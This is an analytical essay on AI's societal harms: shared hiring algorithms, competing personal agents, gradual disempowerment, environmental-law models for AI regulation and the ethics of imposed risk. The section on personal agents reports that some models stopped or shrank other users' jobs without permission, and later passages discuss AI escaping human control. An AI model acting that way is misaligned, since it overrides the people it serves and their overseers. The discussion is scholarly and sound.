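In hiring, the loss may fall heavily on a few people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one firm after another rejected. He eventually learned that the firms all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. If just one firm had used it, he would have had other chances.

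In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that asks applicants to play online games and scores them on traits such as appetite for risk. Employers rarely shared exactly the same model, since pymetrics usually trained one for each client on games played by that client's staff. But most of the games were the same, and an applicant's results remained valid for 330 days.

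Ten percent of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation for any of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if every position had rejected that share independently, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied, but Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rates and also found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Four percent of those who applied for ten positions still got no recommendation. By contrast, repeated rejection was close to chance in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which probably used a mixture of methods and suppliers.

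The excess doesn't prove that the models were wrong about anyone, since some applicants may have been unsuited to every job they tried. However, when pymetrics scored 939 applicants on 495 models for the researchers, each applicant passed at least 52. An applicant who searched fairly widely would need about 25 applications to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected by every model, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

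*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which employers are worse off when they use the same screening algorithm, but applicants benefit on average. Even then, a few applicants can be rejected by every employer.

An individual right could help more here than in the newspaper case. Someone whom every employer rejects has an identifiable loss, and a right to retake the games or have a person read her application might give her another chance. If she refused to play, she would not get the job. She would also need to know that the rejections had a common source, and perhaps no single employer could tell her that. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want public agencies to obtain records from the screening companies, which can follow one applicant across many employers.

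### Personal agents that share a resource

People increasingly send AI agents to book, buy and work for them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which several people's agents need the same limited resource. They compared teams in which each person had her own agent, and the agents could exchange messages, with a single agent that served everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models they tested:

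| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A research group's overnight computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Testing machines before a software deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

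In the fourth setting, group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Selfishness explains only part of this. In the computing scenarios, some models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, though Opus 5 never did. But many agents did nothing. With one OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, an agent often placed the order before reading a message that contained someone else's request.

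The single agent has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. Everyone has to trust it with their requests, and it has to decide whose needs matter most. The researchers settled that question in advance by assigning each job a value, but real users would dispute those values.

Separate agents that followed common rules often did as well as a single shared agent. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients for the same day and act on information from relatives raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score to 95.3%, above the single agent's. In reruns of group bookings where Opus 5 teams had failed, 73% honoured the request when the booking system blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, compared with about 46% without the block. A user can choose a considerate agent for herself, but she cannot impose such rules on other people's agents, so the clinic or the booking platform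 has to do it.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, spoke to Canadian MPs about a proposed AI law that never passed. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she thought that checking each product for harm to individuals would miss how markets, courts and politics change when huge numbers of AI agents act in them. She wanted every regulator to study how AI would affect its ability to do its job.

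### From experiments to whole societies

These results are better evidence that such effects can happen than of how large they would be in a whole society. Volunteers in the story experiments wrote a few sentences on a set topic, and those in the 2024 study could not write their own prompts. A novelist can look for an unusual idea, and a publisher tired of similar manuscripts can pay more for a strange one. But people who use the same models every day for years might grow more alike than people who use one for twenty minutes.

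Every scenario in *Worse Together* involves a conflict over something scarce, so the paper cannot show how often agents will face such conflicts in ordinary life. The hiring study is stronger in this respect because it used real applications, but it covers only one company with an unusual method.

The causes of changes across a whole society are also hard to identify. Thomas and Bartolo report that the number of Americans receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after claimants had to start using ID.me, a facial identification service. Presumably some of those who stopped receiving benefits were fraudsters and others were entitled to the money, but nobody knows how many were in each group.

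*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers as fitting the same pattern, in which scientists who use AI benefit individually but research as a whole narrows. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who do not. If the narrowing is real, it could matter more than short stories becoming more alike, because science may depend more on a few unusual ideas than on the quality of the average one.

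### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to human influence over society. Its argument is about what could happen and is not based on an experiment.

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did more and more work better and more cheaply than people, companies that kept their human staff would lose business, so most would replace them. Governments would then depend less on taxes from wages and have less to fear from strikes. People would also turn to AI for news, advice and companionship, so they would have less influence on one another's opinions. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, because those who profit from AI could pay to shape the law. All this could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system rebelling.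 Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence could end in an existential catastrophe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far. The scenarios are weakest in explaining why people who are less needed would become unable to object. A slow process gives voters time to notice and respond. Politicians still court pensioners, for example, because they vote, even though they no longer work.

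A supporter of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers, on whom the state still depends, and that elections might mean less if the state depended on nobody. Oil states offer a partial test of this reply. Many governments that rely on oil revenue are not very accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive such a change if they already exist. The argument is therefore a good reason to monitor how much governments and companies still depend on people, but it does not show that voluntary adoption of AI will make people powerless.

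### Whether societal harm is only harm to individuals

A sceptic may object that a society has no feelings, so any harm to society must be a harm to particular people. On this view, a distorted election matters because it leaves voters with worse government or less say in it. The law could then protect those people directly, through consent and individual rights, without needing a concept of societal harm.

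The conclusion does not follow, even though the premise is plausible and fits the newspaper case, where the whole loss consists of 10,000 people each losing £200 worth of scrutiny. A resident cannot protect herself by refusing the AI assistant, because her £60 subscription will not keep the paper open. She also cannot sue her neighbours, who had every right to cancel. If 7,000 of them did, each could truthfully reply that the paper would have closed even if he had kept his subscription. A right to scrutiny of the council would help only if somebody else had a duty to pay for it.

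A levy of £36 on each of the 10,000 residents would raise the £360,000 a year that the paper needs (6,000 × £60), and each resident would keep something she values at £200. Every resident could prefer this to losing the paper, but she could not bring it about by her own choice.

The objection is still a useful test, because anyone who alleges a societal harm should be able to say who is worse off. That is easy for the newspaper but harder for the short stories. Readers in the 2024 experiment enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more, and someone who reads only a few might never notice that they are alike. The people worse off would be those who missed out on unusual stories they would have loved because nobody writes them anymore, and no study has estimated how many such readers there are.

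The levy passes this test but brings back the problem of consent, because in a real town some residents would value the scrutiny at less than £36 and would still have to pay.

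## Whether environmental law is a good model for AI

Before officials could set such a levy, they would have to learn that the newspaper was in danger and hear from residents who did not want to pay. Environmental law has had institutions for this since about 1970, and Smuha would copy three of them for AI: impact assessments with public comment, an independent monitoring agency, and legal rights that people can use without having been harmed themselves. Unlike the pollution taxes and fines Ben-Shahar wanted for data, none of these puts a price on harm.

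Smuha chose environmental law because pollution, like AI's harms to society, can add up from many small acts and may cause damage long afterwards.

### The institutions Smuha would copy

EU law requires an environmental impact assessment before authorities approve a project that is likely to have significant environmental effects, such as a motorway or a refinery. The developer writes a report describing those effects, including how they combine with the effects of other projects, and the reasonable alternatives it considered. The authority publishes the report, gives the public at least 30 days to comment, considers the comments and gives reasons for its decision.

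Under Smuha's version, a public body that wanted AI to help decide welfare claims would go through these steps:

1. Before designing or buying the system, it would assess the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and justify its design choices.
2. It would publish the assessment and invite comments from anyone interested.
3. If it went ahead, the system would have to meet standards on matters such as record-keeping, accuracy and bias.
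4. Once the system was in use, the public body would evaluate it regularly and let independent auditors examine it. The public would see at least the auditors' conclusions.

The monitoring agency would resemble the European Environment Agency, which gathers data from national bodies and publishes it for policymakers and the public but cannot fine polluters or close factories. For AI, a new or existing body would track effects on interests such as equality and the rule of law, including the combined effects of many systems over several years.

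The rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that European countries signed in Denmark in 1998. It lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. People may also comment on plans and projects, and challenge decisions in court. Smuha would create similar rights over AI that public bodies use, including systems they buy from companies. She would also consider extending them to private systems that have become part of public life, such as social networks.

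Smuha slightly overstates the right to go to court by describing it as open to all members of society. Countries may require a claimant to show a sufficient interest in the case, but they must treat recognised environmental organisations as having one. This mattered in *Trianel* (2011), when a German branch of Friends of the Earth challenged a coal-fired power station at Lünen. German law let such groups enforce only rules that protected individuals' rights, but the EU's Court of Justice held that they must also be able to enforce environmental rules that protect the general public. A German court then set aside the preliminary permit, but the company obtained a new approval and the station opened in 2013.

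It is harder to bring a case before the EU's own courts. In *Carvalho* (2021), they refused to hear a challenge by families to the EU's climate targets, because climate change affects everybody and the families could not show that the targets singled them out. A similar rule for AI would exclude cases about the harms that Smuha is worried about.

### Froomkin's impact notices for mass surveillance

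*Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) proposed an American version of the impact assessment. Anyone planning mass surveillance in or through public spaces would first have to publish a "privacy impact notice". Lawmakers could apply the requirement only to government projects, or extend it to companies, online spaces and even the National Security Agency.

His model is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), under which officials go through up to four stages. For a city that wanted cameras with facial recognition, they might work like this:

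1. Officials check whether the law covers the project at all.
2. They check whether regulators have already exempted projects of this type because they do little harm. A camera that only counts cars might qualify.
3. If no exemption applies, they write a short assessment. The process ends there if they find no significant impact.
4. Otherwise they write a full impact statement, which covers unavoidable harms and possible alternatives, and the public comments on a draft.

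Opponents could sue if the notice was incomplete, and a court could order the city to redo it. The threat of delay gives the city a reason to reduce the surveillance at the third stage to avoid the fourth. The city might blur faces, delete recordings after a fixed time, or use microphones that measure noise without recording conversations.

American federal agencies already write privacy assessments for many of their own computer systems, but outsiders cannot challenge a bad one in court. Froomkin cites research that found some of these assessments inadequate. He would also require regular reports after a project starts, because organisations keep finding new ways to link old data.

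Froomkin accepts that the impact notices he proposes would protect privacy less than European law does, since a city that disclosed everything could still go ahead with its plans. He hopes the notices would give lawmakers the information they need for stronger rules. Ordinary privacy notices fail because hardly anyone reads them, but an impact notice can work if one journalist or campaign group reads it and objects.

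One of his suggestions was that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality might be able to amend its NEPA rules so that environmental impact statements also cover surveillance. This is no longer possible because the council rescinded those rules in 2025.

### What EU law already requires

Parts of all three institutions now exist in EU law on data, platforms and AI, but each lacks something important.

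| Environmental law | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment with public comment | Assessments of data protection, fundamental rights and systemic risk | No general right to comment before the decision |
| European Environment Agency | Reviews by the EU's AI Office, and researchers' access to platform data | No independent body that regularly measures AI's effects on society |
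| Right to information | Public summaries of some assessments, and notices to people affected by high-risk systems | No special right to the full documents |
| Right to go to court | Complaints to regulators, and lawsuits by people whose own rights are at stake | No general right to sue on behalf of the public |

The GDPR already requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must seek the views of those people "where appropriate", but it does not have to publish the assessment.

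From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will add a fundamental rights assessment for many high-risk systems. It will apply to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, sets out what the assessment must contain. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often; who may be affected; the specific risks; the human oversight; and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then send the result to a regulator. The July 2026 amendments let it refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same information.

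The Act as passed in 2024 also requires public bodies to put a summary in an EU database, though the entries for police and migration systems are not public. Residents may therefore learn about a system, but the Act gives them no chance to comment before officials decide to use it. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) discusses public participation in such assessments, but its advice is for EU-funded researchers and is not binding.

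On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft form for fundamental rights impact assessments and asked for feedback by 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The public can therefore comment on the draft form but has no right to comment on completed assessments.

The duty also does not address the hiring problem that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Recruitment software counts as high-risk, but most private employers do not have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. Even if they did, each would assess only its own use, and nobody would have to consider an applicant whom many employers reject because they all use the same supplier. An environmental assessment, by contrast, must cover how a project's effects combine with those of other projects.

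### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

Two other sets of rules come closer to dealing with harm to society. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact. They must then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish a report. The public sees the report only afterwards, and companies may remove confidential material from it.

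The AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the older platform law deals with systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The platform law explicitly covers elections, public debate and fundamental rights. The AI Act covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which they take to mean risks significantly greater in those models than in others. Large-scale discrimination might therefore not count if older models discriminate just as much. A model could also stop being classed among the most advanced when better ones appear, even though it had become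 no safer.

The Act also requires a significant impact on the "Union market". Hacker and colleagues would read this broadly, because a distorted election may have no obvious economic effect. The wording probably reflects the EU's legal power to harmonise rules for its internal market. Smuha notes that the EU similarly justified its first environmental laws by their effect on trade, because its treaties did not yet give it explicit power over the environment.

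The industry code of practice that accompanies the AI Act narrows the focus further. It names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not one of them, although developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

When a developer builds its model into a very large platform, the AI Act generally presumes that the platform's risk assessment is enough. That can work only if the platform studies how the model and the platform work together. Hacker and colleagues cite the sexual deepfakes that Grok made on X, where the model produced the images and the social network spread them.

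### Monitoring, complaints and late rules

No European body does for AI what the Environment Agency does for air and water. The closest is the Commission's AI Office. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Office gave a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum, whose co-chairs come from a campaign group and a company. But the AI Office also enforces the Act and promotes innovation, so it is less independent than Smuha's agency would be. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks.

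Smuha criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act because it gave people no right to complain to regulators. Under the final Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain without showing personal harm. But the Act does not guarantee the complainant a decision, and access to the courts depends largely on national law. People can also ask for an explanation when a significant decision about them relied on certain high-risk systems.

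The main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The July amendments moved them to December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's research service, one reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

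The amendments did not go through some of the scrutiny that environmental law requires for a motorway. When the Commission proposed them, a lawyer told Euronews (2025) that the process skipped the usual impact assessments and consultations. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* makes the same complaint about the final law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that lawmakers weakened the Act's safeguards before they applied.

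### How environmental impact assessments have performed

American agencies rarely write a full environmental impact statement. Froomkin cites an estimate of about one for every hundred projects that reach the short assessment. Many of the other projects avoid a full statement because their sponsors promise to reduce the damage. Some critics call this an evasion, while others see it as the system's main success, because the threat of a full statement makes sponsors improve their plans early. Nobody has followed up enough of these projects to know which view is right, or even how often sponsors keep their promises.

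The wider research is not very encouraging. *Environmental impact assessment: Retrospect and prospect* (Jay and colleagues, 2007) found that assessments had only limited influence on development decisions. They may still have improved plans before the formal decision, but that effect is much harder to measure.

Full environmental impact statements are slow. The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that they took an average of four and a half years and that the final versions averaged 661 pages, though they cover the largest and most disputed projects, which would often be slow anyway. Congress responded in 2023 with a two-year deadline and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices. Even two years would be too long for most AI systems, because a developer might replace the model several times before officials finished assessing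 it.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court made impact statements harder to challenge. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The responsible agency had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that the agency had paid too little attention to the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that judges should give agencies substantial deference and that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects such as new oil wells. It also held that a flaw in a statement does not necessarily require a court to cancel the project's approval.

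If lawmakers copied this approach for AI, an assessment of a general-purpose model could leave out the products other companies would build with it. The developer could call each chatbot or hiring tool a separate project, although much of the harm would come from those products. A law based on NEPA would therefore have to explicitly require assessments to cover foreseeable uses by customers.

NEPA also controls only procedure, so an agency that has honestly described serious damage may still approve the project. Something similar happened in Britain, where the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful, partly because its data protection assessment was inadequate. The police revised their procedures and later resumed using the technology.

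Assessments can stop a product, though. When the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite's rewards for watching videos, it objected partly because TikTok had launched the scheme without first properly assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the scheme within months. The difference is that the Commission could order TikTok to suspend the scheme and fine the company, whereas a court that finds a fault in an American impact statement usually just sends it back to the agency.

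### Damage to democracy has no agreed unit

Regulators can limit air pollution because they can measure it and estimate what it does to people. Fine particles, for example, lodge deep in the lungs, and a review for the World Health Organization found that adults' risk of death rises by about 8% for each additional 10 micrograms of these particles per cubic metre of air. If 10,000 adults die each year in a city where the average is 15 micrograms, cutting that average to 5 would eventually prevent about 740 of those deaths a year (10,000 − 10,000 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 741).

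Regulators can measure a factory's smoke in tonnes, but they have no comparable figure for a recommender system's effect on an election. Froomkin makes the same point about privacy, which he says has "no standard unit". Hirsch, who had earlier compared data to oil, replied that regulators could count the records a company leaks in the same way. Froomkin answered that inspectors can sample air and water from outside a factory, but they cannot see a company combine or store data. He added that even when they know how many records leaked, they have little idea how much harm followed. He is right about the harm, since a million leaked email addresses may do less damage than one leaked diagnosis.

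The causes are also harder to isolate than with pollution. A particle affects lungs in much the same way from year to year, but voters learn to distrust fake videos and platforms change their software every week. Researchers can still run something like a dose study. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 users who agreed to leave one of the platforms before the US presidential election, some for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break had no significant effect on polarisation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. But those who left still lived among friends, politicians and journalists who used the platforms, so the experiment could not show how the platforms had affected the country as a whole.

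Smuha replies that regulators can measure the concrete parts of an abstract interest. This works quite well for noticing change. For example, if officials stop giving reasons for welfare decisions after a council buys new software, someone should investigate. Measurement works less well for setting a limit, because no study shows how many unexplained decisions a democracy can tolerate.

However, not all of environmental law depends on such limits. A planning authority may have to weigh a rare orchid against a village's need for a bypass, though no common unit measures both. It publishes the evidence, hears objections and makes a decision that it has to defend. Officials could do the same with AI. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a European Commission method for EU-funded researchers rates the likelihood and severity of harm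 to each right on four levels. The method doesn't use numerical scores or average across rights, so a system that seriously threatens privacy cannot make up for this by doing well on equality.

Even where dose studies exist, regulators still have to choose a limit. The World Health Organization recommends an annual average of no more than 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, but the EU has chosen a limit of 10 from 2030. Governments can also measure pollution and still fail to act. The European Court of Auditors found in *Air pollution* (2018) that most EU countries were still breaking air quality rules and doing too little about it.

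Environmental law is therefore a better model for procedures than for numerical limits. Smuha does not claim more than this. She accepts that the analogy will sometimes fail, that environmental law has its own faults, and that different interests may need different protection.

### Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation

*The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) makes the more basic objection that risk regulation usually assumes people will use a technology, which leaves only the question of how to make it safer. Most AI laws are a form of risk regulation, which tries to reduce a technology's harms across society while keeping its benefits.

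An agency that assesses a facial recognition system, for example, can measure how often it misidentifies people and demand fewer errors. But greater accuracy also makes the system better at following everyone, and the agency may neglect what constant surveillance does to a city because that is hard to measure.

The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment fits Kaminski's description closely. It begins with how the organisation will use the system and does not cover whether it should use one at all. Environmental assessments are better on this point because NEPA requires agencies to consider alternatives, including doing nothing. A law modelled on it would make a council explain why it needed software for welfare claims instead of more staff.

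Kaminski also distinguishes two kinds of risk regulation that people often confuse. In the corporate kind, found in voluntary frameworks from Singapore and from NIST, the US standards agency, organisations manage AI risks as part of their ordinary risk management, alongside threats such as cyberattacks. In the environmental kind, outsiders can see the assessment and object. She thinks campaigners often ask for the environmental kind and get the corporate one. The 2021 draft of the AI Act leaned towards the corporate kind. It let most developers certify themselves when a system mainly threatened rights, though it required outside checks for many products that could injure people.

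Her other main criticism is that risk regulation does little for people who have already suffered harm. NEPA has this weakness too, because a successful claimant wins a better statement and no money. Environmental law can afford the gap because people can also sue polluters for damage. In AI law the gap is wider. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, but a claimant needs a loss such as an injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Discrimination or loss of privacy is not enough on its own. (People can claim compensation for breaches of the GDPR, but only if the case involves their personal data.)

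### Adding individual rights to impact assessments

Kaminski would keep risk regulation and add tools from other fields. Regulators could ban systems that do not work, such as software marketed as able to read a job applicant's personality from her face. They could license others for particular uses, require training for the people who operate them, and withdraw the licence if harm appeared. People affected by a system would have a right to know about it, to challenge its decisions and to obtain compensation.

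For welfare software, a council would first publish an assessment that included the option of not buying it. If the regulator agreed, it would license the software for sorting claims but perhaps not for accusing anyone of fraud. A claimant who lost her benefits would get an explanation and could ask a person to reconsider. If many appeals succeeded, the regulator would have evidence that the assessment was wrong, and could suspend the licence.

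Kaminski expects lawsuits to provide this kind of evidence too, because they force organisations to disclose things that regulators have missed. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports her view. From 2015, the government used an automated system that spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights to work out whether they had been overpaid welfare. This produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. Deanna Amato challenged hers, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was unlawful. The case helped end a practice that had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

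But an earlier claimant, Madeleine Masterton, had not got a ruling, because the government reduced her debt to zero after she sued. An organisation with the kind of right that environmental groups have under the Aarhus Convention could have challenged the scheme itself, and the government could not have ended that case by cancelling one person's debt.

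## Whether a society may accept AI risks for people who refuse them

Officials can learn from an impact assessment how dangerous an AI system is, but they must still decide whether they may expose people to that danger over their objections. Driving raises the same problem, since road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, including pedestrians who never agreed to share the streets with cars. Requiring everyone's consent would let any one person stop all driving, while requiring no one's would let a majority risk a minority's lives whenever it considered the risk acceptable.

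Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly everything, could put everyone's life at risk, and nobody could avoid that risk by staying at home. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. The complaint is reasonable, but no company could get permission from each of eight billion people. The inventors of the car could not have got everyone's permission either.

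### Paying people for the risks they bear

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from strong individual rights. Nobody may harm a person without her permission, however much other people would gain. He then asks what follows when an action only might harm someone, and considers three rules:

- Forbid the action, and punish it even if it hurts nobody.
- Permit it if whoever does it compensates the people it actually hurts.
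- Permit it if whoever does it compensates everyone it puts at risk.

Requiring consent for every risk would forbid most ordinary activities. If people may instead impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm, others are left afraid, because someone who spends a year expecting an attack that never comes gets nothing for her fear.

The second rule also fails for the worst AI risks. A company can pay the family of a pedestrian killed by its self-driving car, but if its AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Under the third rule, the company would have to pay in advance. At $1,000 a person, paying eight billion people would cost $8 trillion, and somebody would still have to decide what to do about people who would refuse any sum.

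Nozick thinks people who forbid a risk may owe compensation too. If a society makes itself safer by stopping a man with epilepsy from driving, which most other people may do, it should compensate him, perhaps by paying for his taxis. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he defends the state similarly, arguing that it may stop people from enforcing their own rights dangerously but must compensate them. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, thinks this defence fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, the rule about the driver is plausible.

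Nozick argues that a society that bans people with epilepsy from driving must compensate them for the disadvantage, but that it owes nothing to someone it forbids to play Russian roulette on unwilling victims. People who hope that AI will cure them could therefore have a claim to compensation if a ban on superintelligence is more like the driving ban than the roulette ban.

### Risks that everyone must share

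The philosopher Onora O'Neill values informed consent in medicine but argues that it is useless for choosing public health policies. A patient can refuse an operation that others accept, but neighbours who share a water main get the same water, so they cannot each choose how clean it is. It would be just as hard to let each person choose whether to accept the risks of launching a superintelligent system.

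A government's decision about AI risks applies to everybody, so nobody can demand a personal veto over it, but that does not determine which risks the government may impose. A city that keeps its lead pipes to save money also makes one decision for everybody, and that does not justify exposing residents to lead.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. A pedestrian faces some danger from traffic, but she also benefits from ambulances and delivery vans, and she may be a driver too. If a town sent all its lorries down one poor street, the residents could object that they bore the danger while others got the benefit, even if the town as a whole was better off.

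*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that analysts often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its severity. The result is the same whether the people in danger share in the benefits or get nothing, so standard risk analysis can miss this difference.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) first sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide whether to take it. The same person can have all three roles. The head of an AI company, for example, makes the decisions, profits from them and would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. A farmer in Malawi would face the same catastrophe without having any say, and might wait a long time for the benefits.

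The difficulty with Hansson's test is that somebody has to judge what is to a person's advantage. Suppose a woman likes her life as it is and would not risk it for a chance of living for centuries. If officials overrule her because they think the gamble is good for her, they are making the judgment that Mill thought adults should make for themselves.

### Small gains to many and grave losses to a few

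Disputes about imposed risk often depend on aggregation, the adding up of different people's gains and losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on a worker, Jones, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes.

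Suppose Jones's pain is 100,000 times as bad as one viewer's disappointment. If a million people are watching, their total disappointment is ten times as great as his pain, so someone who adds up the losses would leave him there until the match ended. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, however large the audience. On his theory, contractualism, people should follow principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of the match herself, and that objection is much weaker than Jones's.

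Taken strictly, this might seem to forbid building a bridge, since the work may kill someone while each commuter saves only ten minutes a day. Scanlon replies that people could also reasonably reject a ban on everything that might cause a death, because it would restrict their lives too much. On his view, builders may go ahead if they take reasonable precautions.

Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He would add up smaller claims only if each is serious enough to compare with the gravest one. On this view, no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death, but enough people each losing a leg might.

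On either view, faster email for billions of people could not justify leaving a few of them to die. Cures for fatal diseases are different, because the patients who need them also stand to lose their lives. The best arguments for taking risks with AI appeal to benefits like these cures, so objecting to aggregation is not enough to defeat them.

### Judging a risk before or after the harm

Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) would compare them before anyone knows who will be unlucky. His main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed.

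About 1,000 children will die if doctors choose the second vaccine. If we judge the choice by its outcome, doctors should choose the first, because each of those deaths is far worse than a limp. Frick defends the second because it gives every child better prospects. A parent who knew nothing special about her own child might well choose it too.

But this reasoning could also justify finding cures by forcing people chosen by lottery into deadly experiments, since everyone's prospects improve before the draw if the cures save enough lives. Frick rejects the scheme because he thinks each step of a policy must be justifiable when somebody carries it out. By the time the experiments start, the doctors would be killing someone who is no longer at equal risk with everyone else. Similarly, a company that learns its medical chatbot is dangerous for people with a particular disease cannot excuse itself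 by pointing to the low average risk at launch.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another problem, arguing that judging risks beforehand cannot explain why society owes anything to people who lose a fair gamble. If the second vaccine was justifiable to a child who later dies, her family seems to have no complaint. Yet most people would think that the family should get help, and that victims of useful but dangerous AI should too.

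### Eight billion people and a 1-in-1,000 risk

In Frick's example, the vaccine works in some children and fails in others. If it all came from one batch that was either good or useless, each child would be just as likely to die, but the children would either all live or all die.

Suppose an AI system gives each of eight billion people a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. The risks might be independent, as when a medical system makes unrelated mistakes with different patients, or a single shared risk, as when one system could escape human control and kill everybody.

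| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's risk of death | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected number of deaths | 8 million | 8 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 0.999 |
| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | 0.001 |

If 8 billion people each face a 0.1% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, whether the risks are independent or shared. The actual number will almost certainly be within 10,000 of 8 million if the risks are independent. If everyone shares a single risk, there is a 99.9% chance that no one dies and a 0.1% chance that all 8 billion do.

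There are reasons to distinguish these cases, and the reasons conflict. Anyone who considers only each person's own chance of dying, or only the number of expected deaths, has to treat the cases alike.

Zameska argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that we owe justifications to actual people, so the objections of victims who are certain to exist should take priority over those of victims who may never exist. This seems to make the independent risks harder to justify, because they will kill about 8 million people, even if nobody can name them yet, while the shared risk will probably kill no one. The independent risks also let the survivors benefit at the expense of the dead, whereas a shared risk treats everyone the same.

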